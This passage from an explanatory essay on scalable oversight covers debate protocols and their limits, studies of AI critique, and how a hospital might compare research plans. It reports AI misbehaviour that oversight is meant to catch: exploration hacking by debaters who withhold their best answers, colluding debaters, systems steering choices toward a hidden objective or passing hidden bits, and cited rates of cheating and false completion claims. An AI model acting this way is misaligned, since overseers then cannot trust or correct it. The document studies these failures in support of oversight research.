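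Barnes commented on the result under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the forum post that announced it. She praised its formalization of the problem, but did not think the result should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She commented before the correction, which did not remove the need for stable arguments.

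The main theorems are also limited to questions whose "yes" and "no" answers both have checkable proofs. Whether a number is prime is one such question, but whether a packing is optimal generally isn't if NP ≠ coNP. If Alice is defending an optimal packing, her only argument may be the long one that goes through every alternative.

### The cost of ruling out alternatives one by one

We can use the payoff formula to calculate how much this long argument would reduce the payoff. The calculation below applies results from the papers cited here to a claim of optimality, but it does not appear in any of them.

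Suppose x is optimal and there are N = q^d alternatives. Alice splits them into q groups and claims that no group contains anything better than x. She splits each group in the same way until, after d splits, each claim is about a single alternative, which a human can compare with x. Every claim along the way needs all q of its subclaims, so the whole argument is a tree of "and"s and ρ = q. The payoff that an honest Alice can count on is therefore

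1/ρ^(d+1) = 1/q^(d+1) = 1/(qN).

Halving the alternatives each time, so that q = 2, gives her the most for a given N.

With eight alternatives, Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/16. If Bob is honest, he agrees at the start that x is optimal, and Alice receives exactly this amount. Suppose instead that Bob lies and says x is certainly not optimal, so Alice loses the initial reward. He then says that exactly one of the two halves of the alternatives contains something better, but he can't tell which, so each half has a ½ chance of containing nothing better. He raises this probability to ¾ for each quarter after the next split, and to ⅞ for each single alternative after the last. These probabilities are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing on average from the splits. At the end, a human confirms that the chosen alternative is no better than x, and Alice gains 1 − ⅞ = ⅛. Bob ends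 up 1/16 worse off than if he had been honest.

With 2²⁰ alternatives, about a million, the same lie leaves Bob's last probability wrong by one part in a million. Lying reduces his final-round reward by about one two-millionth of the maximum. Alice still has the advantage, but training would have to detect a difference that small.

Bob's own error must be smaller still. In the theorem, the upper limit on the size of the circuit that computes his strategy is proportional to

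q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question. To conclude that Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at equilibrium, the theorem sets η to ε/ρ^(d+1), which here is ε/(qN). With q, n and ε fixed, Bob's size limit then grows in proportion to d²N².

| Alternatives | Splits | Honest Alice's guaranteed payoff | Limit on Bob's size, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
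| 8 | 3 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 1/32 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1/2,048 | about 180,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1/2,097,152 | about 760 billion |

In the last row, a program that compares every alternative with x makes about a million comparisons, so Bob's size limit grows much faster than the work of checking everything directly. The same theorem requires Alice to have a stable argument and be able to answer the subclaims on all but a tiny share of questions, about one in 210 million with a million alternatives and ε = 1%.

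These figures for Bob are upper limits, and a smaller Bob might be enough. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether any of the factors in his size can be reduced. But a later result shows that no improvement to the protocol can completely remove the overhead of this argument.

### Why a better protocol does not help

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but she also states an answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers, using a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a human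 settles the last one.

If Alice's original answer is wrong, a single debate exposes her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. This bound holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob only has to know how Alice's argument depends on her answers, not which of them are false.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that depends on what most published papers show. If Alice says that two-thirds of them support her and most actually do not, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must fail to support her, so a random choice among them has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her. If she says that 50 out of 99 support her, one false answer could change the result, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive. With five levels of 99 subclaims each, there are about 9.5 billion final claims, but if ρ is 4 at every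 level, about 3,000 debates are enough to expose a false answer with 95% probability.

An argument that rules out alternatives one by one gets no such saving. Every subclaim matters equally, so Bob chooses among them with equal probability. If Alice defends B+C by repeatedly halving the 16 combinations, Bob reaches A+D in only one debate out of 16. A stricter limit on sensitivity would make Alice lose at once, but she would also lose at once when defending A+D, which is optimal.

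Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can question but not look inside. A checker that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − δ in every case needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d judgments on such a tree, even if it can see the whole tree and question Alice as much as it likes. When the tree rules out N alternatives one by one, ρ^d equals N, so with a million alternatives and 90% reliability, the checker needs at least 800,000 judgments. The count includes judgments that an honest Bob predicts for himself, so Bob could do most of this work instead of people.

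This is the covered list from the first section again, and a second debater can't reduce the number of look-ups by much.

### Arguments that avoid the list

The lower bound applies to a particular tree of claims, so Alice can avoid it with a better argument. For packing, Alice can present a price per unit of weight. With 100 items, checking the resulting bound takes a few hundred multiplications, additions and comparisons instead of 2¹⁰⁰ judgments. Even if the check took 1,024 steps and Alice defended it by halving, her guaranteed payoff would be 1/2,048 rather than 1/2¹⁰¹.

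The steps of a price argument are still joined by "and", since one false step can invalidate the bound. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that in such cases the debaters prove precise mathematical subclaims in a system such as Lean and debate only the subclaims that depend on uncertain evidence. A program could then check the price, while the debaters argued about whether the items have the stated values.

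Weakening the claim can also make it stable. Suppose Alice claims only that at most 1% of the alternatives are better than x, and in fact none is. More than 1% of her answers would have to be wrong before the conclusion became false, so ρ is at most 100, however many alternatives there are. If the claim is false, Bob can pick 300 alternatives at random, and by the rule of three from the section on searching, he will find a better one at least 95% of the time. Debate can therefore support a claim about how common better solutions are with a modest amount of work, but the claim that there are none has a ρ equal to the number of alternatives, unless some structure in the problem allows a shorter argument.

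### Whether debaters can learn to win

When a debate has a winning strategy for the honest side, training still has to find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions. For each question, one debater, Alice, proposes an answer, the debaters exchange arguments, and the judge announces a verdict. The debaters know what class of rules the judge's rule belongs to, but not which rule it is. They never see the correct answers, so they have to learn from the verdicts alone.

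Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can never learn by competing but can learn by cooperating, after only a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperative Bob raises objections to help the judge reach the right verdict, not to defeat Alice. The case for debate depends on Bob wanting Alice to lose, so this result raises a doubt about that case, though it may not apply to ordinary problems.

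A few wrong verdicts can also cause many mistakes. For any fixed number m greater than 1, there are problems in which the best learner makes at most m mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of m × k mistakes when the judge errs k times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the correct answer each time, k errors in those answers cause only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. Suppose m is 10 and the judge errs in 100 of 10,000 debates. Ignoring constant factors, the debaters could then give about 1,000 wrong answers, which is a 10% error rate when the judge's is only 1%.

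Lechner and colleagues also expect the advantage of AI systems over people to come more from what the systems have learned about the world than from computing power. They think even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems. If they are right, Bob may be very good at finding better packings in problems like those he was trained on and still miss one in an unfamiliar problem.

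### Answers that no available rival can beat and defend

The two-statement debate about packings relied on Bob naming a better packing, which prover-estimator debate doesn't allow. If Alice offers B+C, Bob can give a low probability that it is optimal, but he can't answer with A+D. UK AISI lists the loss of counterarguments among ten gaps in the theory of debate, and asks for a protocol that restores counterarguments without bringing back obfuscated arguments.

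The list refers to the 2025 version of the protocol, but most of it still applies after the correction. Besides Bob's size and the infeasible method of constructing him, UK AISI lists his need for more computing power than Alice and how accurately Alice must estimate probabilities to choose which subclaim to pursue. Two gaps concern stability. Most real arguments have at least one step, such as the first interpretation of the task, where a single mistake ruins the argument, and nobody has shown in general how adding independent evidence can stabilize an unstable argument in ordinary language. UK AISI also asks for protection against systematic human errors and for versions of the results that fit Bayesian methods of oversight.

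The remaining gap, which concerns optimality most directly, is that a debater might withhold its best answer so that training never rewards it. This is called exploration hacking. If both debaters know about A+D but offer only B+C, the judge's verdicts give them no reason to change. UK AISI suggests a protocol in which debaters can propose extensions to solutions that are "correct but not maximal". For example, if Alice packed only A, Bob could propose adding D.

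UK AISI also points out that the theorems give no guarantee for problems without a perfect answer, where "the debate could output anything". It suggests seeking a proof of honesty instead, so that a debate would at least produce the model's best guess. A packing problem always has a best answer, but the debaters may be unable to find it or prove that it is the best. The completeness guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument.

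A debate that allows counterarguments still puts pressure on Alice, because she loses if Bob can find a better solution and convince the judge that it is better. Training therefore favors answers for which he can't do both. Having to convince the judge can exclude good solutions even when Bob finds them. Suppose his plan is better only if 40 separate conditions hold, and all of them do. Alice can assign each condition a 97.5% chance of holding and still consistently claim that exactly one fails, so the plan does not work. A slightly worse plan with several independent reasons in its favor is easier to defend and may win.

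How much a victory by Alice says about her answer therefore depends on the rivals she faced. Whoever runs the debate can make Bob more demanding by giving him more time, a solver, or a different model from Alice's, and can let a program settle any dispute about weights and values. Anyone who reports the result should include these details. (Where several answers are equally acceptable to the judge, debate doesn't control which of them Alice chooses, a freedom that "Judging a plan whose value has no agreed measure" returns to.)

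## Judging a plan whose value has no agreed measure

Anyone can find a packing's value by addition, so naming A+D is enough to show that B+C is not the best. But most plans have no value that people can calculate and agree on. Suppose a hospital has $100,000 for one study on preventing falls among older patients, and an AI system proposes a trial of non-slip socks. The sample is large enough, the method is sound and the costs add up. For the same money, the hospital could test whether pharmacist reviews of patients' sedatives prevent falls, but the plan omits this option.

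Comparing the two studies requires estimating what each would achieve. One rough method is to multiply the chance that a study changes the hospital's practice by the benefit if it does. Here the benefit is the cost, in thousands of dollars, of treating the falls the change would prevent.

| Study | Chance of changing practice | Benefit if it does | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-slip socks | 50% | 200 | 100 |
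| Sedative review | 20% | 650 | 130 |

The opportunity cost of an option is the value of the best alternative it rules out. The budget covers only one study, so the opportunity cost of the sock trial is 130, and a hospital that chooses it ends up 30 worse off than it could have been.

This ranking depends on a guess. If the sedative study has a 15% chance of changing practice instead of 20%, it is worth 97.5 and the sock trial is better. Even a careful judge who has read all the relevant research may be unable to tell 15% from 20%.

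### What a critic can point to

If the sample is too small, a critic can quote the sentence that gives its size and show the calculation. But close reading won't reveal the sedative study, because it isn't in the plan. A critic has to think of it, check that it fits the budget, estimate the value of both studies and convince the hospital that the difference is real, which is much of the work of writing a new plan.

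Leaving out the sedative study is a flaw only if that study is worth more than the sock trial. Every plan leaves out countless studies, most of which would be worse. So a critic who lists ten things the hospital could have studied has not yet shown that the plan is flawed.

### What studies of critique have measured

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw up to eight of these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without help. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw to mislead readers, people found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

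Most of the models' critiques pointed out relevant information that a summary had left out. In one example, a summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom but did not mention that it was in a video game. A critic could find this omission by comparing the summary with the story, but the hospital has no such text to compare with its plan.

Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help people compare answers, which is closer to choosing between plans. Critiques written by people made the comparisons more accurate, but model-written critiques gave only small improvements that could have been due to chance. In another test, they used a model to pick the better of two summaries. Relying on its overall prediction of whether a summary was flawed worked better than relying on the severity of the flaws it could describe. An AI reviewer's low rating of a plan may therefore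 be worth investigating even if the reviewer cannot name a serious flaw.

Recent AI reviewers are much stronger. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms concerned issues that no human reviewer had raised. But each criticism addressed one aspect of a paper and counted as correct only if the issue existed in that paper, which leaves little room for the objection that the researchers should have studied something else.

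Some tests look for omissions. *AblationBench* (2025) tests whether models can read a paper and name missing ablations, which are experiments that remove or change part of a method to see what it contributes. It scores answers by whether they match reviewers' suggestions, so a valuable experiment that no reviewer thought of gets no credit. By contrast, the grading scale in *ScholarPeer* (2026) gives its highest marks to an AI review that finds a critical flaw, a theoretical connection or important earlier work that every human reviewer missed. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) looks for missed concerns only after a system has committed to its final review. It also warns that a longer search can add objections that fail a check against the evidence.

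These tests use papers whose question is already settled, and tests of research plans usually fix the question too. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses a model to grade plans for a given research scenario against a list of criteria. The model is also given an expert's plan, but only as an example of one possible approach. A plan can therefore get full marks without being as good as the expert's.

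*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) compares human and AI proposals for the same eight projects, none of which has a single right answer. All four AI reviewers scored the AI proposals about a point higher than the human ones. A panel of human experts showed no such bias and preferred the human proposal in five of the eight projects. But experts had chosen the projects in advance, so the comparison does not show whether either group would have noticed a better project.

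None of these studies appears to have given reviewers a sound plan and measured how often they named a better question. Researchers could do this by adapting the planted-flaw method that Saunders and colleagues used. A panel could rank ten plans for the same budget, and researchers could show reviewers only the second-best and count how often they proposed the best plan, or another that the panel preferred to the one shown.

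### A procedure for comparing plans

Since critics may not think of a better alternative, the hospital has to look for alternatives separately. It can do this in five steps.

1. Write down the aim, the limits and the criteria before anyone reads a plan. The aim here is to prevent falls, not to find out whether socks work. Someone who chooses the criteria after reading the sock plan may favor whatever a sock trial does well, such as giving a quick result.
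2. Ask independent sources for rival plans. Give them the aim, the budget and the criteria, but don't show them the first plan.
3. Compare the plans in pairs, with the authors' names removed. Each judge should decide alone before discussing the plans.
4. Record which sources were asked, what instructions they received, which plans they proposed and why the judges rejected the losers. A later reader can then see, for example, that nobody asked a physiotherapist.
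5. Claim only what the comparisons support, such as "three of four judges preferred this plan to each of five rivals, using criteria fixed in advance".

The second step needs sources that differ in what they know. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, even though the three AI models came from different companies, while pairs of human reviewers overlapped in 3%. A pharmacist and a ward nurse may therefore add more than several extra models. UK AISI lists how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent as an open problem, so the number of sources is only a rough guide.

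Judges also need to be independent of one another. Suppose each of five judges has a 70% chance of preferring the better plan. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if all five follow the same critique, they are right only 70% of the time. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique's choice of issues may have drawn the ratings together, although four people are too few to show this.

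Agreement within one panel is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Each time, one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

Judges can pick a winner from six plans in five comparisons if the winner of each is compared with the next plan. Comparing all 15 pairs takes longer but shows whether the judges' preferences are circular. Either method finds the best of the six only if the judges rank them correctly, which is also an assumption of debate.

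A narrower question can make ranking easier. The sedative study is worth more than the sock trial if its chance of changing practice is above 100/650, or about 15%. A pharmacist may be able to judge whether the chance is that high even if nobody can reliably score the two plans out of ten. If experts disagree about whether it is, the hospital should report that the plans are too close to rank.

The claim in the last step is that the plan is better than a named rival, and it is made separately for each rival. When many plans come from one source, the sampling rule can also put an upper limit on how common better plans are in that source's output.

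### When to stop searching

Each new rival takes time to obtain and compare. Suppose that consulting another specialist costs 2, in thousands of dollars, and has a 10% chance of producing a plan worth 130. If the best plan so far is worth v, the search gains on average

0.1 × (130 − v) − 2.

This is positive only if v is below 110. The sock trial is worth 100, so the hospital should consult the specialist, which would gain it 1 on average. If it already had a plan worth 115, consulting the specialist would lose it 0.5 on average.

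The economist Martin Weitzman published the general rule in 1979. Each possible search has a reservation value z, which is the value of the current plan at which the search would exactly pay for itself. If the search costs c and finds a plan of uncertain value X, then z satisfies

c = E[max(X − z, 0)],

where E means the average over the possible values of X. Weitzman's rule is to carry out the search with the highest reservation value first, and to stop when the best plan in hand is worth at least as much as every remaining reservation value.

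It can be best to start with the option that has the smaller average gain. Suppose the hospital could also survey its nurses, at a cost of 4, with an even chance of getting a plan worth 112. With the sock trial in hand, the survey alone gains 2 on average, twice as much as consulting the specialist. But the survey's reservation value is 104 and the specialist's is 110, so the rule puts the specialist first. That order gives an average final result of 102.8 after costs, compared with 102.5 for starting with the survey. The specialist should go first because the hospital can still run the survey if the specialist has nothing better. If it starts with the survey and gets the plan worth 112, consulting the specialist is no longer worth the cost, so the hospital gives up its chance at the plan worth 130.

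The rule assumes that the costs and chances are known, the searches are independent, the hospital can return to an earlier plan, and only average results matter. But the 10% is a guess. If the true chance is 5%, the reservation value is 90 and the hospital should keep the sock trial. It should write down its estimate before searching and lower it if similar specialists keep finding nothing. The plans' values are also estimates, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high, so a small lead over a rival is weak evidence that the plan is better.

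The same reasoning can be used to decide whether to double a search that draws repeatedly from one source. After n draws, another n have an even chance of producing a new best, as the section on searching explained. Suppose each draw, including the comparison, takes effort worth 0.2. After 10 draws, 10 more take effort worth 2, so they are worthwhile if a new best would be more than 4 better on average. After 80 draws, doubling the search takes effort worth 16, so a new best would have to be more than 32 better on average. The required improvement doubles each time the search does, while the chance of a new best stays at a half.

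### When a good enough plan is enough

The hospital might reply that it doesn't need the best study, only one that is worth the money. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. A decision-maker sets a threshold and accepts the first option that meets it. He argued that people rarely have the information or time to find the best option.

Weitzman's rule also produces a threshold, calculated from the cost and prospects of further search. If consulting the specialist cost 4 instead of 2, the threshold would be 90 instead of 110, and the hospital should accept the sock trial even though it might miss a plan worth 130.

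Satisficing works well if the threshold doesn't depend on the plan under review. Suppose the hospital could spend the $100,000 on grab rails, which already have good evidence to support them, and expects them to save 90. The threshold is then 90 regardless of what the AI system proposes, and the sock trial passes. If the hospital had instead read the sock plan first and decided that 100 sounded reasonable, the threshold would not have protected it against a poor plan.

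Satisficing also requires the loss from falling short of the best to be small. For a single hospital, the sock trial falls short by 30. If 100 hospitals would act on the result, with the same costs and benefits at each, the shortfall is 3,000. Consulting the specialist still costs only 2, and it is worthwhile as long as the current plan is worth less than 129.8 per hospital.

### Choosing among plans that all pass

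A threshold also leaves the AI system free to choose among all the plans that meet it. Suppose 20 plans are worth more than 90, and a few of them require motion sensors from one company. If the system always proposes one of those few, each plan passes its study, but after ten years the hospital may depend on that company. Checking each plan separately would not reveal the pattern.

Hilton, Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*. They consider tasks with many acceptable answers, where no single failure is catastrophic. An AI system might use its freedom to choose among those answers to pursue a hidden objective, such as favoring the sensors, or to pass on hidden information. For example, choosing one of 16 equally good plans can convey 4 bits.

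One example in the post is an AI system that gives sound advice about which experiments to run but consistently leaves out issues the researchers have overlooked. In the comments, one reader called this ordinary underperformance. If people can recognize an overlooked issue once they see it, they will prefer a plan that mentions it to one that doesn't. This supports comparing plans in pairs, but a comparison helps only if at least one of the plans mentions the issue.

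Choosing at random would prevent the system from favoring the sensors. The hospital could draw lots if it had a complete list of the 20 plans, but usually nobody has such a list. Rewarding the system for varied output may not help, since it can vary the wording and keep the sensors. The hospital could also accept only plans whose text produces a certain hash, a short code calculated from the text, but UK AISI points out that a system could reword its preferred plan until the code matched.

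Hilton and colleagues propose a game between two AI systems instead.

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output without seeing the test.
3. If the test does not label her output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that the test does not label evil.

Bob might choose the test "uses that company's sensors". If Alice proposes a plan that uses them, Bob wins by offering an equally good plan without them. If the sensors are necessary for a good plan, Bob has no such alternative and Alice wins. A feature Alice favors without good reason therefore gives Bob a way to beat her.

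With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose uniformly at random among the high-scoring outputs. Bob's is to pick at random a test that labels just one output evil. With 20 equally good plans, he catches her one time in 20. Hilton and colleagues also assume that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score. For example, someone might be able to remove a security flaw from a program without making it less useful. Under this assumption, at least half of Alice's outputs are good.

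A 50% guarantee is weak, because if each of ten plans independently had a 50% chance of being bad, at least one would almost certainly be bad. Hilton and colleagues admit that the equilibrium argument "leaves much to be desired", partly because it assumes unlimited computing power. They suggest limiting Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe, so that he looks for meaningful features instead of trivial differences in wording. They also warn that if Alice and Bob share a hidden objective, they might cooperate in the exploration hacking described in the previous section.

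The reader who raised the earlier objection doubted that the game could make bad outputs rare, because Bob could choose a test that labels good outputs evil, which would push an otherwise harmless Alice towards bad ones. Someone defending the game in the discussion of *Unexploitable search* replied that it might make Alice cover the range of reasonable answers and might stop her choices from serving the same hidden objective across many tasks. The defender doubted that it could make every kind of harmful output rare in cases such as hidden flaws in code. The post reports no experiments. The defender suggested training a model to write insecure code and then checking whether playing the game brings the rate of security flaws back to normal.

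Even if the game worked perfectly, it would not find the best plan. Alice and Bob could choose randomly among 20 acceptable studies and never consider the sedative review. Random choice can also lose value. If plans pass at 90 and the visible score goes no higher, a plan worth 91 is as likely to be chosen as one worth 129. The hospital can reduce this loss by having the judges compare plans first and drawing lots only among those they cannot rank.

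### Research tasks without clear criteria

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that some research tasks are especially risky to delegate to AI systems. It calls a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically wrong, and the paper includes among these the task of deciding how to divide resources among research directions. The hospital's choice between socks and sedatives is a small example of this kind of decision.

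The main concern is the use of AI systems to research whether more advanced AI systems are safe. If developers train a system on human approval, its remaining errors will tend to be the kind people consistently overlook. Systems that share training data and methods may also make the same errors. For example, ten papers may all find that a new model is safe and all be wrong because they rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave.

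Science often recovers from bad judgment because later work exposes it. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think that AI safety research cannot rely on this, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone found the error. A mistake about the sock trial would be far less serious, so their argument for getting such judgments right the first time applies less strongly to the hospital.

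The argument rests more on reasoning than on direct measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. People could detect these failures, and the figures don't measure how well AI systems choose research questions. In the physics study, experts rated AI-written proposals about as highly as human-written ones. But if experts are poor judges of which research will prove valuable, their ratings don't establish that the proposals are equally good.

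Breaking a judgment into smaller questions may help, such as whether the sedative study has more than a 15% chance of changing practice. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these questions can still require judgment, so splitting the task is useful only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole. They also note that current oversight methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. In the hospital's case, the chance that a study changes practice and the benefit if it does may both depend on how willing doctors are to prescribe fewer sedatives.

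Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on completed research that is too recent to be in their training data, since the results are known. Researchers could use this method to test an AI system's choice between two questions, but only where someone had studied both. If the hospital runs the sock trial, it will find out whether socks prevent falls, but not what the sedative study would have found. Another hospital may run the sedative study, but this is less likely if both hospitals ask the same AI system for a plan.
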